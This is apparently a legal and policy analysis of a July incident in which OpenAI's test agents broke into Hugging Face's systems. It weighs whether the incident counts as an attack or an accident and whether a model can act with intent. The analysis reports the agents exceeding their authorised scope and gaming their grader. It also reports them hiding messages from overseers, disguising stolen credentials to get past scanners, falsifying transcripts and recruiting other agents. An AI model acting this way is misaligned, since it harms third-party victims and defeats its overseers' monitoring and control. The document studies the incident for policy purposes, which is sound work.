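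| Covered cyber incident under CIRCIA, on the proposed criteria | Yes | Yes | Yes, unless the intruder had lawful authority |
| Certifiable act of terrorism | No, the aim is money | No, nobody sought to coerce | No, without evidence of an aim |
| War exclusion as the Merck court read it | No | No | No, without evidence of military action |
| Exclusion for state-backed cyber operations | No, unless the criminal works for a state | No, if the developer is private | No, unless the insurer can show a state's involvement |
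| Attack in the ordinary sense | Yes | No, unless the model itself counts as a hostile actor | Cannot tell |

Lawful authority leaves a small uncertainty. The company knows whether it hired a tester, but it may not know whether a government agency had legal authority to enter its servers, and an anonymous log will not show this. In practice, responders would treat such an intrusion as unauthorised until someone showed otherwise.

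As in July, nobody could tell from the log alone whether the incident was a crime or an escaped test. Even the decoys, which a detective would normally treat as signs of guilt, may be methods the model learned because they raised its score.

For the July incident, the rows for PPD-41 and CIRCIA would have been the same on 16 July, when Hugging Face suspected an outside hacker, and on 21 July, when OpenAI came forward.

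### Do the definitions already cover an intrusion by a model?

Most cyber definitions depend on effects, so they already cover an intrusion by a model. This is the best argument against treating autonomous misbehaviour as a gap in the law. Federal emergency funding works the same way. Under the U.S. Code, the Secretary of Homeland Security may declare a "significant incident" when one has occurred or is about to, and other resources are likely to be insufficient. The Secretary does not have to identify a culprit. The declaration gives access to a response fund for which Congress authorised $20 million a year, although the power to declare expires in November 2028 (U.S. Code).

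On classification, the argument succeeds. A definition of "cyber incident" that also mentioned AI models would bring in little that PPD-41 leaves out.

Much of the response set out in PPD-41 would work just as well when no hostile person is behind the incident. If federal agencies had run all of its lines of effort from the day Hugging Face locked the agents out, asset responders could have helped the company close its flaws and looked for other organisations with similar ones. Threat responders could have collected evidence, identified further victims such as the four other services whose accounts the agents had entered, and traced the agents to OpenAI. They might also have brought the two companies' investigations together sooner.

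"Pursuit" is of little use when attribution leads to a developer that admits responsibility and wants to help. The developer then has to stop every related test, keep the transcripts, and find out whether other models have learned the same habits. PPD-41's tasks include mitigating "the immediate threat", which officials could reasonably read to include asking a developer to stop a run. But the text does not mention the developer's part in the response, and whether anyone could compel a developer to stop depends on emergency powers.

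OpenAI would also be both the source of the intrusion and an "affected entity", because the same agents had taken over its own package server and research cluster. Under PPD-41, federal responders generally defer to affected entities in notifying other private victims and the public. That deference makes less sense for a company whose own models did the damage, while other victims are waiting to hear about it, than for a company that a criminal has robbed. The directive allows for exceptions but has no guidance on how responders should treat a company that is both victim and source.

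Some recent measures depend even more heavily on there being an enemy. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) described the national cyber strategy of March 2026 as treating cyberspace as a domain of conflict in which the government must confront adversaries and, where necessary, punish them. According to *Presidential Memorandum Authorizes Vetted Private Companies to Conduct Offensive Cyber Operations* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, President Trump signed a memorandum in August to let vetted American contractors conduct surveillance and offensive operations under federal direction. The permitted targets are foreign criminal organisations that operate online, so the programme doesn't cover an escaped test at an American laboratory. Logged activity of unknown origin is riskier, because investigators could mistake it for a criminal group's work and send contractors after the wrong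 computers. In July, for example, the agents' base outside OpenAI was an application that belonged to an uninvolved customer of Modal.

The threat of sanctions can still make a developer more careful, even though it cannot deter a model in the way it might deter a gang. Deterring negligence requires different evidence: what the developer's staff knew, which warnings they ignored, and what precautions they could have taken.

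The reporting system is also biased toward incidents with an adversary. CISA must use CIRCIA reports to identify the techniques that "adversaries use" to overcome security controls (U.S. Code), and it must brief congressional leaders on the "national cyber threat landscape", including the number of reports from the preceding month (U.S. Code). The new reporting form that CISA released on 9 November 2026 includes questions about whether an incident involved malware, social engineering, hacking techniques or an insider threat, and it describes the intruder's activity in terms of MITRE ATT&CK, a framework for adversary behaviour (Mascellino).

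A victim could accurately describe the Hugging Face intrusion in those terms, since the agents did use hacking techniques, and the technical details would help other defenders whatever the motive. But if the report recorded only the techniques, analysts could mistake a fault in one developer's training for a hostile campaign and warn companies about an enemy instead of a model. The problem is in what the form records and how analysts use it, and CISA could fix much of it by adding a question about the incident's suspected origin.

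Officials can also write powers that don't require an adversary. Under White House memorandum NSPM-12, the director of the National Security Agency may order protective action on national security systems in response to a suspected "threat, vulnerability, or risk" that is substantial enough, or to intelligence of an adversary's "capability and intent" to target them. An escaped model could meet the first ground without anyone having to decide what it intended.

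The power covers only national security systems, and it protects the system under threat but does not extend to the developer that runs the model. In 2024, Wasil and colleagues asked for a clearer division of responsibilities among agencies in AI emergencies, and for a hotline whose staff could recognise one. Such a hotline would have been most useful to Hugging Face between 13 and 21 July, when the company had a detailed log of the intrusion and was looking for a hacker.

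## What makes an incident an accident

The intrusion into Hugging Face could be called an accident if no hostile person was behind it, and the headline of Claims Journal's *OpenAI Models Hacked Another Company's Systems by Mistake* (2026) did so two days after OpenAI came forward. "By mistake" describes OpenAI fairly well, since the company did not mean to attack anyone, but it is a poor description of the agents, which picked out Hugging Face and worked for days to get in.

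### Looking for causes

Safety researchers add to the legal idea of unintended harm by explaining how accidents happen. Either a part fails, or several parts combine in a way that nobody foresaw. On 29 October 2018, a Boeing 737 MAX flown by the Indonesian airline Lion Air crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. Indonesian investigators listed nine contributing factors without ranking them. According to Cranfield University's *Lion Air Flight 610*, one investigator told reporters that removing any one of the nine would have prevented the crash.

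Accident investigators want to know what to change so that the harm does not recur. *Title 49* of the U.S. Code requires the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) to establish the "cause or probable cause" of transport accidents. The Board's 1997 rules, in *Title 49* of the Code of Federal Regulations, describe its investigations as fact-finding proceedings that have "no adverse parties" and do not determine anyone's rights or liabilities. The NTSB told the Senate that it is not a regulator and works through safety recommendations. Criminal investigators, by contrast, have to show that a particular person did something with a particular state of mind, and people who fear prosecution have good reason to say less.

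### Disaster declarations

Federal disaster law rarely requires officials to decide whether an event was an accident. The Stafford Act, the main statute on federal disaster aid, provides for two kinds of declaration, which the U.S. Code's *Title 42* defines as follows:

- An emergency is any occasion on which the President determines that states and localities need federal help to save lives, to protect property and public health and safety, or to avert a catastrophe.
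- A major disaster is any natural catastrophe or, "regardless of cause, any fire, flood, or explosion" that the President determines has done enough damage to warrant major disaster assistance.

The definition of an emergency depends only on effects, but that of a major disaster also depends on cause. An event other than a fire, flood or explosion qualifies as a major disaster only if it is natural. If an AI agent opened the gates of a dam, the flood could be a major disaster. If it shut down a regional power grid, the blackout could be an emergency but not a major disaster, although an identical blackout caused by a snowstorm could be both. Congress introduced this difference in 1988. Until then, both definitions ended with the words "or other catastrophe".

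Federal aid is more limited for an emergency than for a major disaster, according to *Stafford Act*, a training page from FEMA, the federal disaster agency. But FEMA also notes that the President may sometimes declare an emergency without a request, while a major disaster declaration requires one from a governor or the head of a tribal government. The gap has little to do with AI, because it would also apply to a blackout caused by a hacker or a faulty software update.

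The emergency preparedness part of the same title avoids the problem. The U.S. Code's *42 USC 5195a* defines a hazard as an emergency or disaster that results from a natural disaster or from "an accidental or man-caused event". Harm done by a model would be either accidental or man-caused, and officials would not have to decide which.

### When an accident investigation passes to the FBI

Transport law requires a decision about intent. The NTSB's investigations of most transport accidents take priority over those of other federal agencies, and the rules reproduced by FindLaw give the Board first right to the wreckage. Since 2000, the U.S. Code has required the Board to give up its priority to the FBI if the Attorney General, in consultation with the Board's chairman, determines that circumstances "reasonably indicate" that an "intentional criminal act" may have caused the accident. The Board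 may still continue its own investigation. Under a separate provision, a federal law enforcement agency that merely suspects such an act can require the Board to help preserve the evidence.

"Accident" has a broader meaning under the statute than in ordinary speech, since it includes a crash that a bomb may have caused. The Board can therefore start work based on the damage alone and address the cause later. The rule also settles in advance the kind of dispute that the CSB and ATF had after the explosion in West, Texas.

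The Board has no jurisdiction over computer intrusions, so the rule did not apply in July, but it could apply to a model that controls transport equipment. Suppose an AI agent manages a fuel pipeline and has an uptime target. A safety device keeps shutting the line down when the pressure rises, so the agent disables it and feeds false readings to the control room. The pipe then bursts and kills a worker. The Board investigates fatal pipeline accidents, but its staff would find signs of sabotage and a cover-up, and the Attorney General could reasonably pass priority to the FBI.

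Once investigators learned that the agent had acted alone, the FBI would have nobody to accuse of an intentional crime, because no employee wanted the device off and criminal law does not treat a model as an offender. Prosecutors might still consider whether the operator had been reckless, but recklessness would not make the burst intentional. The handover rule distinguishes only between intentional crimes and everything else, so the case would belong with the Board, as would a burst caused by a corroded weld.

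The Board may well be the right agency to lead the investigation, since its engineers know more about pipelines than the FBI does. But the statute has no procedure for returning priority to the Board. The two agencies could add one to their agreement on accident investigations, which Congress told them to revise in 2000. The special duty to preserve evidence also applies only when a crime is suspected, but in this case investigators would urgently need the agent's transcripts and a copy of the model whether or not anyone had committed a crime.

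### The case for calling the intrusion an accident

The argument for calling an incident an accident starts from what people intended. OpenAI called the models' actions unintended and "a byproduct" of attempts to solve the tests. *OpenAI’s Autonomous AI Intrusion into Hugging Face* (2026), an analysis by the British law firm Mishcon de Reya, similarly concluded that malicious intent had not motivated the models' behaviour.

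An engineer would also recognise some causes of the behaviour as manufacturing defects. Training had rewarded some of the agents' earlier cheating. According to OpenAI, the research model that drove the intrusion had also trained while the earlier message board and the route to the internet were open. In effect, the company had trained the model in one faulty environment and tested it in another.

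The intrusion fits the safety researcher's idea of an accident even better, because several of the properties that together caused it were useful on their own. OpenAI wants agents that persist at hard tasks. It also trains some agents to work together, and it believes the unauthorised messaging began when models carried that habit over to tasks they were supposed to do alone. Agents with these habits were given impossible tasks and access to a shared package server, and monitoring was weak. As with the nine factors in the Lion Air crash, removing any one of several conditions might have prevented the break-in. The remedies are also technical. OpenAI can isolate its tests better and change its training, whereas punishing the agents would achieve nothing.

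All this explains why the agents behaved as they did, but it does not make their actions accidental. A burglar's upbringing may explain a burglary, but the householder still needs to know that someone is trying the windows. Defenders of the accident label can reply that a burglar is a person who can answer for the crime, while a model is a product. That distinction matters when a court is assigning blame, but much less while an incident is under way.

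### The Boeing 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX crashes are the best test of the accident label, because everyone agrees they were accidents even though the aircraft's software counteracted the pilots' attempts to stop it. The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier models, and in some conditions they tended to push its nose up. Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to push the nose down by tilting the stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. MCAS acted when the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps retracted and a sensor showed the aircraft meeting the air at too steep an angle.

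NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) reports that on the Lion Air flight, the left angle-of-attack sensor wrongly read about 20 degrees higher than the right one. MCAS relied on a single sensor. The pilots could counter its nose-down commands with switches on the control wheel, but if the reading was still too high five seconds after they released the switches, MCAS issued another command. It did so more than 20 times in six minutes. The crew fully countered all but the last few commands, which they countered only in part.

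A different crew had survived the same fault on the aircraft's previous flight. The captain used two cutout switches to disconnect the motor that moved the stabiliser. When he reconnected it, the problem returned almost at once, so he disconnected the motor again and the crew adjusted the stabiliser by hand for the rest of the flight.

On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed in similar circumstances, killing 157 people. Three days later, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grounded the model. The FAA (2020) says it acted on evidence of a possible link between the crashes, before either investigation was complete.

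| Feature | MCAS on the 737 MAX | OpenAI's agents |
|---|---|---|
| Departure from the designer's aim | Followed its programming, but on a false reading and with a result Boeing did not want | Broke their instructions to get a better score, with a result OpenAI did not want |
| Adaptation to obstacles | Repeated the same command | Found new routes when someone closed the old ones |
| Recruitment of help | None | Assigned work to one another and talked other agents into joining |
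| Concealment | None by the software | Disguised some commands and files, mostly to get past automated checks |

### Which differences matter while the event is running

The designer's aim matters less to responders than to the courts that later assign blame and the engineers who look for the fault. A pilot in a diving aircraft has to stop the dive whether or not the software is following its programming, and Hugging Face had to shut out the intruder whatever OpenAI had wanted. The agents' disregard for their instructions does matter to responders, however. Wijk and colleagues found agents that recognised Hugging Face as outside their task and carried on, so responders would be unwise to rely on a written order to stop.

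The largest difference is that AI agents can adapt to attempts to stop them. MCAS could not bypass the cutout switches, so a crew that used them in time and left them in the cutout position could keep flying. OpenAI tried something comparable when it repaired its package server in early July. It found that by 8 July, agents were hiding messages in folder names instead of files and had reached the internet through a different flaw. Wijk and colleagues saw the same pattern on a smaller scale. For example, when a security scanner rejected files containing a stolen access token, an agent planned to disguise the token.

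The FAA had also tried a partial remedy after the Lion Air crash. In November 2018 it ordered crews to use a revised procedure but let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. The second crash followed four months later. Acting on an incomplete diagnosis is therefore dangerous even with simple automation. But the second crash repeated the failure in the first, so engineers who understood that failure could remove it. OpenAI's agents, by contrast, found a new route after OpenAI removed the one they had been using. Responders dealing with an adaptive system have to stop the agents themselves, and watch for new routes until the agents are stopped. They may also have to protect their own conversations, because OpenAI reports that the agents obtained credentials for Hugging Face's messaging platform.

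When agents recruit other agents, responders have more to stop. On the message board, one agent coordinated others and sent out hundreds of assignments. In a random sample of 30 agents, Wijk and colleagues found that nine had received work from this coordinator, directly or through other agents. The coordinator had taken over from an agent with less time left, which passed on its notes. Some agents acted as recruiters and pressed others near the end of their runs to try experiments that could ruin their own scores. OpenAI described another case, in which an agent paused because it doubted it had permission to run code on Hugging Face's systems. A second agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline.

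Shutting down one agent in such a group achieves little if the others have its notes. Responders need to find the shared channel, stop every run that uses it, and keep later runs from accessing what remains there. After 13 July, a new set of agents found the old message board and adopted the message-signing method its users had developed.

Unlike a cockpit crew, the responders in July were also split between those who could see the problem and those who could stop it. The Lion Air pilots could see that something was wrong and had the switches within reach. In July the victim could see the intrusion but could not stop the runs, and the developer, who could stop them, did not know about the break-in.

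Concealment matters both during an event and afterwards. During it, responders need to know whether they can trust the records, whatever the reason for any tampering. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents disguised commands mainly to fool the grader, often worked around automated security checks, and showed only rare and weak signs of trying to deceive people. Whom the agents meant to deceive matters for blame. But one agent labelled a malicious change to Hugging Face's code as temporary diagnostics, and an engineer who believed the label would have been misled whoever it was meant for. The safest course is to rely on logs that the agents cannot alter, though this would probably have made little difference in July because the tampering that investigators found was small in scale.

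In the 737 MAX case, people concealed information about the aircraft. The House Transportation Committee's *The Boeing 737 MAX Aircraft* (2020), a preliminary report by the committee's Democratic staff, accused Boeing of hiding the existence of MCAS from pilots. It also found that Boeing had not disclosed that a warning about disagreeing sensors did not work on most of the fleet. Indonesian investigators confirmed that neither the flight manual nor the crew's training had covered MCAS, according to PBS's *Inadequate training contributed to Boeing crash in Indonesia, report finds*. The omission is evidence for blaming Boeing, but it also made it harder for the crews to work out what was happening.

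### What accident investigators would still lack

Accident investigators have long dealt with complex automation, and the Boeing 737 MAX was grounded without anyone having to attribute intent to MCAS, its automated flight-control software. The FAA traced the danger to specific features of the design, and Boeing changed them. The new software compares readings from both angle-of-attack sensors, activates only once each time the angle becomes too steep, and leaves the pilots enough control to recover.

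Besides the software, investigators examined Boeing's assumption that pilots would quickly recognise and correct an unwanted MCAS command. The NTSB found that Boeing's simulator tests had reproduced the stabiliser's movement but not the false sensor reading that caused it, so the test pilots never faced the confusing alarms that came with the real fault. The NTSB chairman, Robert Sumwalt, described a gap between the assumptions used to certify the aircraft and what the crews experienced.

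The same approach would suit the July intrusion. An accident board would ask why the on-call staff let the June run continue, why news of the message board did not reach the leaders who handled the July outage, and what OpenAI had assumed about its sandboxes. Staff might answer more freely if the board were not looking for someone to prosecute.

Wijk and colleagues carried out something close to such an inquiry, but only on terms that OpenAI accepted. The NTSB has priority over other agencies by statute and must publish its reports. Congress could give an AI board similar rights, so the lack of access is a reason to create a stronger investigator, not to reject the accident label.

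Proving that a repair had worked would be harder for an AI model than for Boeing's MCAS. The FAA could check that the revised MCAS acted once and then stopped, and its review drew on more than 4,000 hours of Boeing's flight and simulator tests. A trained model has no single line of code that makes it break into other companies' servers. Developers can make such behaviour rarer and test for it, but a new model or a harder task may bring it back. After the July intrusion, OpenAI told Wijk and colleagues that even its own researchers could not use the model that had driven it.

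An accident board would also need help with events that, unlike a plane crash, are still going on when the investigation starts. OpenAI's agents were breaking into its research cluster while Hugging Face was still investigating the earlier intrusion. The NTSB could not have grounded the 737 MAX itself and depended on the FAA to do so, and an AI board would likewise need a partner with the power to stop a developer's runs. Its investigators would also need to learn from security teams how to work with records that the system under investigation may have altered. Mishcon de Reya said that security planning can no longer assume intelligent adversaries are always human.

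## Whether a model can act with intent

Whether the July intrusion was an attack or an accident depends partly on whether a model can have aims of its own. Criminal law has the most precise terms for this question because, for most serious crimes, prosecutors must prove the defendant's state of mind (the mental element) as well as the act.

### The four mental states

The American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars, published the Model Penal Code in 1962 as a template for state criminal law. The Code has no legal force of its own, but many states have drawn on its ranking of four mental states.

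| Mental state | Example in a person | What it could mean for a model |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose: the person's conscious object is to cause the result | A trader burns down a rival's shop to ruin the business | The model chooses its steps because they lead to the result, and would drop them if the result were already secure |
| Knowledge: the person is aware that the result is practically certain | A shopkeeper burns down the shop for the insurance, aware that the flat above will burn too | The model predicts the result as nearly certain and carries on |
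| Recklessness: the person consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk | A landlord hears that the shop's wiring throws sparks and leaves it alone | The model registers a serious risk, for example in its written reasoning, and carries on |
| Negligence: the person fails to notice a serious risk that a reasonable person would have noticed | A shopkeeper stacks paper against a heater and never thinks of fire | The model takes a risk that a careful system would have avoided, whether or not it registered the risk |

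Under the Model Penal Code, purpose, knowledge and recklessness all require consciousness or awareness. Negligence does not, so a court could find it without examining the model's internal states. But the Code judges negligence against the conduct of a reasonable person, and nobody has settled what a reasonable model would do.

The Code applies these states to each element of a crime separately. An intruder may enter a server on purpose, know that the owner has not agreed, and be merely reckless about crashing it. Knowing the facts also differs from knowing the rule. An article by legal practitioners on Mondaq, a legal commentary website, describes a hypothetical trading firm whose AI agent learned from an outdated copy of the U.S. Code. The agent concludes that spoofing is legal and places orders that it plans to cancel, which manipulates the market. It knows that it plans to cancel the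 orders but not that the law forbids this. OpenAI's agents, by contrast, had instructions that specified which route was allowed.

### Intent as the best prediction

On one view, a system has intentions if treating it as though it had them is the best way to predict what it will do. The philosopher Daniel Dennett developed this view most fully in *The Intentional Stance* (1987). Someone who wants to know a chess computer's next move could in principle work it out from the physics of the circuits or the design of the program, but it is much easier to assume that the computer wants to win, knows where the pieces are and will choose a good move. Dennett called this the intentional stance. If it predicts a system's behaviour reliably and in detail, he argued, the system really does have beliefs and desires, and having them requires nothing more.

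The July intrusion shows what the stance adds. Someone who knew only how the test worked would have expected the agents to submit the flags they had calculated and stop. Their conduct over the following days makes sense only given their false belief that a grader would check how they had obtained the flags.

Critics reply that Dennett's intentional stance applies too widely, since one can also describe a thermostat as wanting the room at 20 degrees. Dennett agreed that it covers thermostats and held that they differ from more complex systems in degree. A wiring diagram predicts everything about a thermostat that describing its wants would predict, but no such diagram exists for agents that plan for days and change course when someone blocks them.

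In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay (2026) apply this approach to law. They argue that legal intent is a tool courts use to decide which acts have legal effect and who bears the blame, and that it has never simply described someone's inner life. They therefore ask when the law should treat a system's conduct as intentional for a particular purpose. In *Lucy v. Zehmer*, a 1954 Virginia case, a man claimed he had signed away his farm as a joke. The court held him to the sale because of what his words and conduct had conveyed to the buyer. Gervais and Nay add that criminal courts, too, usually infer intent from circumstances.

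The contract example is weak because courts ignore a seller's private thoughts to protect a buyer who relied on the seller's words, and that reason does not apply to punishment. Inferring intent from conduct also differs from defining intent as conduct. A jury that infers a burglar's purpose from the crowbar he carried assumes that he had a purpose in mind, and whether a model has anything comparable is the point in dispute.

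### Consciousness and moral understanding

Others hold that intent requires a mind that experiences something, or at least understands what it is doing. The philosopher John Searle argued in 1980 that a computer could follow rules for manipulating symbols well enough to hold a conversation in Chinese without understanding a word. On that view, an agent that writes "we should continue" has not decided anything. The practitioners on Mondaq make the more cautious legal claim that AI does not have intent in the conventional criminal law sense. They add that even if a court adopted the fiction that it did, the system's opacity might make its state of mind impossible to prove.

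The Code's wording gives this view some support, since it describes purpose as a "conscious object". But its drafters were writing about people, in whom deliberate choice and conscious experience normally go together, so they did not need to say which of the two mattered. Gervais and Nay call the insistence on consciousness "metaphysical denial", but they do not claim that models are conscious. No test can yet show whether a model has experiences, so a legal trigger that depended on the answer would be unusable in an emergency.

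Criminal law already separates moral understanding from intent. A person with a severe delusion may kill on purpose and still have a defence of insanity, because the illness left them unable to appreciate that the act was wrong. They lack a condition of responsibility, but they still acted with intent. A model without moral understanding could therefore also act on purpose in the ordinary sense.

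Some of OpenAI's agents produced moral judgments and acted on them. Wijk and colleagues describe an agent that called the attack malicious and stayed out of it. Another had found email credentials in the test application that the agents had taken over, and asked on the message board whether it could email a researcher for access to a private dataset. A fellow agent vetoed the idea as social engineering (tricking a person into giving access), and the agent that had asked complied, though both were working from a hijacked machine at the time. The transcripts are not enough to determine whether this objection to one email during a large break-in was a phrase learned from human writing or the kind of selective conscience that people also show.

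### A test for intended outcomes

Computer scientists have tried to define intention without deciding whether machines are conscious. *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) assumes that an agent assigns a probability to each possible outcome of its actions and a utility, a number for how good that outcome would be. The agent intends an action if it had at least one alternative and no alternative had a higher expected utility. An epileptic seizure is therefore not intended, because the person has no alternative.

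An agent may intend an action without intending all its consequences. In one of the paper's examples, Louis plants a bomb at a table where his cousin Rufus, who stands between him and an inheritance, will have lunch with Sibella. Louis would not have planted the bomb if it could not affect Rufus, but he would have planted it even if it could not affect Sibella. He therefore intended to kill Rufus but not Sibella.

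Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, refined the definition so that an agent intended an outcome if some other action would have been just as good had it guaranteed that outcome. In their example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and also destroys Alice's car. He intended to get the money, because he would not have lit the fire if he were going to get it anyway. He did not intend to destroy the car, since he would have lit the fire even if the car were going to be destroyed anyway.

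The same test works on a simplified version of the July intrusion. Suppose an agent expects a score of 0.6 if it breaks into Hugging Face and 0.1 if it stays out. It wants information about the grader, and would gain nothing more by breaking in if someone gave it that information. The agent intended an outcome of the break-in if, with that outcome guaranteed, it would expect at least 0.6 from staying out. Getting the information meets this condition.

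| Outcome held fixed | Expected score from staying out | Did the agent intend the outcome? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 | Not applicable |
| The agent has the information | 0.6 | Yes |
| The agent has access to the servers where the information is | 0.6 | Yes, as a means |
| Hugging Face must rebuild its servers | 0.1 | No |

Holding both the information and the rebuilding fixed also gives 0.6. But the definition counts only the smallest set of outcomes that makes staying out as good as breaking in, and the information alone is enough. So the break-in was an intended means of getting the information, and the cost of rebuilding was a side effect.

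Establishing intent takes one more step when an agent has several motives. Suppose information about the grader accounts for 0.3 of the gain and useful credentials for the other 0.2. Staying out is worth 0.4 if only the information is guaranteed and 0.3 if only the credentials are. Neither guarantee alone brings the value to 0.6, but both together do, so the agent intended both outcomes. Ward and colleagues added this step to cover people who give to charity partly to help, partly to look good and partly for the tax deduction, when no single reason would have been enough.

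Whether an outcome was intended can depend on how the analyst divides up events. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner show this with a runaway trolley that a bystander can divert onto a loop of track, where it will hit one man and stop before it reaches five others. The bystander intended only the collision if the analyst treats the collision and the man's death as separate events, but intended the death if the analyst treats them as one. Hugging Face's losses raise the same problem. Rebuilding servers was clearly separate from anything the agents wanted, but the loss of confidentiality was not, because the company's private files stopped being private when the agents read them. An analyst who treats the reading and the loss as one event must count that loss as intended.

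### Unwanted but foreseeable harm

Many lawyers will think a definition that excuses Bob over Alice's car is too narrow. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that it captures only direct intent, in which the agent wants the outcome for its own sake or as a means to something else. Their appendix lists requirements that Hal Ashton had earlier drawn up for intent in algorithms, one of which concerns a person who bombs an airliner to collect insurance on the plane. The bomber does not want to kill the passengers, but the law treats the deaths as murder because they were almost certain to happen. The Model Penal Code classes such deaths as caused knowingly.

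Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner handle unwanted harm through a separate measure, the degree of blameworthiness. It is based on how much the action raised the probability of harm compared with an alternative, and it is lower if the alternative would have been burdensome to the agent. If breaking in raised the chance of an expensive clean-up from 0.05 to 0.95, and staying out took no more effort, the degree is 0.9 even though the agent never intended the clean-up. The analyst may also replace the agent's own probabilities with the ones it should have held. The paper's example is a doctor who never read a warning leaflet and sincerely believed a drug was safe. The result is close to negligence, but someone still has to decide what the agent should have known.

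In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, Ayres and Balkin (2024) propose a way to avoid most of these questions. They argue that current AI programs do not have intentions as humans do, so a law that made liability depend on intent might give immunity to anyone who used a program in place of a person. They propose two techniques that the law already uses. Where a rule requires an intention, the law should presume that a program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. Where a rule requires a mental state of a person or company, the test should instead be whether the people who designed, maintained and deployed the program acted reasonably.

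The presumption reverses the formal test's result for Hugging Face. A clean-up is a foreseeable consequence of a break-in, so the law would treat the agents as having intended it. The presumption also goes further than ordinary tort law, the law of compensation for wrongs. The legal summary that Ayres and Balkin cite treats people as having wanted a result only if they knew it was certain or substantially certain, a much narrower standard than foreseeability.

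Ayres and Balkin defend this asymmetry by arguing that the law examines people's actual thoughts largely to protect their freedom. In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), the U.S. Supreme Court required proof that a person prosecuted for threats understood their threatening character, because a stricter rule would deter people from lawful speech. A program has no liberty to protect and, they argue, nothing to fear from a stricter rule. This is persuasive for compensation, and lawmakers could adopt objective standards even if Ayres and Balkin are wrong that programs lack intentions. But the proposal is mainly meant to hold people and companies responsible for harm. A presumption about what an agent intended does little to help a security team predict which server it will enter next.

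### What the agents knew and wanted

The transcripts from July contain evidence on both points. Wijk and colleagues had AI systems tag the motives of 100 agents that joined the attack on Hugging Face during the busiest hour for joining, on the morning of 11 July. Each agent could have several motives. The systems tagged 97 as wanting information about the scorer (the grading program), its source code or direct access to it, 89 as wanting solutions or records of other test runs, 66 as interested in shared infrastructure or credentials, and 44 as exploring in case something useful turned up. When the systems picked one main motive for each agent, about 60% wanted to understand the scorer and about 30% wanted solutions or records. The investigators had no time to check the tags carefully, and they note that these two motives were often hard to tell apart.

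The record also contains two rough versions of the test that Ward and colleagues propose for systems whose reasoning nobody can see. An observer guarantees an outcome and watches whether the behaviour changes. They illustrate the test with an AI player of the video game CoinRun, which had always found a coin at the right-hand end of the level. When researchers put the coin in front of it, the player still went to the end, so getting the coin had not been a sufficient reason for going there. In July many agents carried on when they already had the correct flag, so getting the flag was not their whole reason either. This fits the finding that they wanted to get past the scorer.

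The second case involves the agent that coordinated much of the cheating research. It sent other agents to look for a connection between Hugging Face's systems and the practice targets that would let agents swap in easier targets. When they found none, it seemed to abandon the attack. The evidence is weak because the agent's transcript ends soon afterwards, and it may have run out of time. A controlled test is no longer possible because OpenAI has deactivated the research model.

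Helping other agents was a less common reason for joining the attack. The AI systems found this motive in only 21 of the 100 transcripts, compared with 25 in which the agent was following another agent's assignment or a division of labour. The motive explains more of the behaviour on the message board as a whole, where agents freely shared discoveries that did not help with their own tasks. Some agents even ended their own runs early to produce information for the rest. One that still had a very large budget considered doing this and wrote "Sacrifice rational." The worked example assumed that an agent cares only about its own score, which is false for agents like this one. The formal test still works if the agent's utility includes the group's success, but an observer who left that out would predict the wrong behaviour.

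The evidence that the agents knew they lacked permission is direct but comes from a small sample. In a scan of between 10 and 30 transcripts, Wijk and colleagues found that agents often recognised their own or other agents' conduct as unintended. They found no agent that had concluded hacking Hugging Face was part of the task. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another noted that the attack was outside the intended scope but reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." In the Code's terms, this looks like knowledge that the access was unauthorised.

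There is less evidence about whether the agents considered harm to the victim. One agent realised that a key it held could reboot or delete Hugging Face's running machines and decided against doing so because of the ethical risks, but it continued to use stolen credentials. This resembles a person who is careful about one risk and reckless about another. However, a single example cannot show what hundreds of other agents considered.

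A scan of all the transcripts found only between three and six agents that considered alerting humans to what other agents were doing, and none that tried. Some treated it as outside their task or saw no way to do it. Others reported their concerns to the message board, as though the other agents were the proper authority.

### Concealment from a grader

Concealment often counts as evidence of guilt, because people hide what they know to be wrong. At least 20% of the agents showed a clear interest in tampering with their own transcripts, and Wijk and colleagues think the true share was higher. About 7% succeeded on a small scale. On 9 July an agent announced a way to insert false text before a command's real output. By the morning of 11 July others could suppress the real output, and one could replace the program that ran the commands with a fake.

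The agents' deception was deliberate by any functional standard. They worked out what the scorer would check, built tools to mislead it and improved those tools over several days, at the risk of crashing their own runs. They almost always targeted the automated scorer. A shorter summary of the findings describes the mislabelled change to Hugging Face's code as typical of the most severe attempts to deceive people.

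The agents expected a program to mark them down and hid their methods from it to protect a score, whereas a burglar wears gloves because he expects the police and fears punishment. The agents' tampering is therefore good evidence that they understood the test's rules and meant to get round them, but much weaker evidence that they thought they were wronging Hugging Face.

### Is a chain of thought evidence of a mental state?

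Most of this evidence comes from the agents' chains of thought, so its value depends on whether that text reflects what produced their behaviour. Researchers call a chain of thought faithful if it does. A model writes its chain of thought before it acts and reads it back as it works out what to do, so the text can help cause the action. But the text can also leave out something that influenced the action more.

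Experiments have shown that models' stated reasoning can omit things that influenced their answers. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions with a hint at the answer, such as a remark that a professor favoured one option. When the hint changed the model's answer, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. In a second experiment, models learned to exploit faults in their training tasks almost every time, but in most of the tasks they hardly ever mentioned doing so.

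A model can easily use a hint without writing anything down, however, while a five-day intrusion is hard to carry out that way. Scott Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind argued in *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025) that a model has much more trouble hiding its reasoning when the task is too hard to do without it. On that argument, the parts of the July transcripts in which agents worked out how to enter a server or whom to assign to it deserve considerable trust, because the next steps depended on them. The reasons agents gave for taking part deserve less trust, because a reason such as "Peers doing it" may have been added to justify a choice that training had already made likely.

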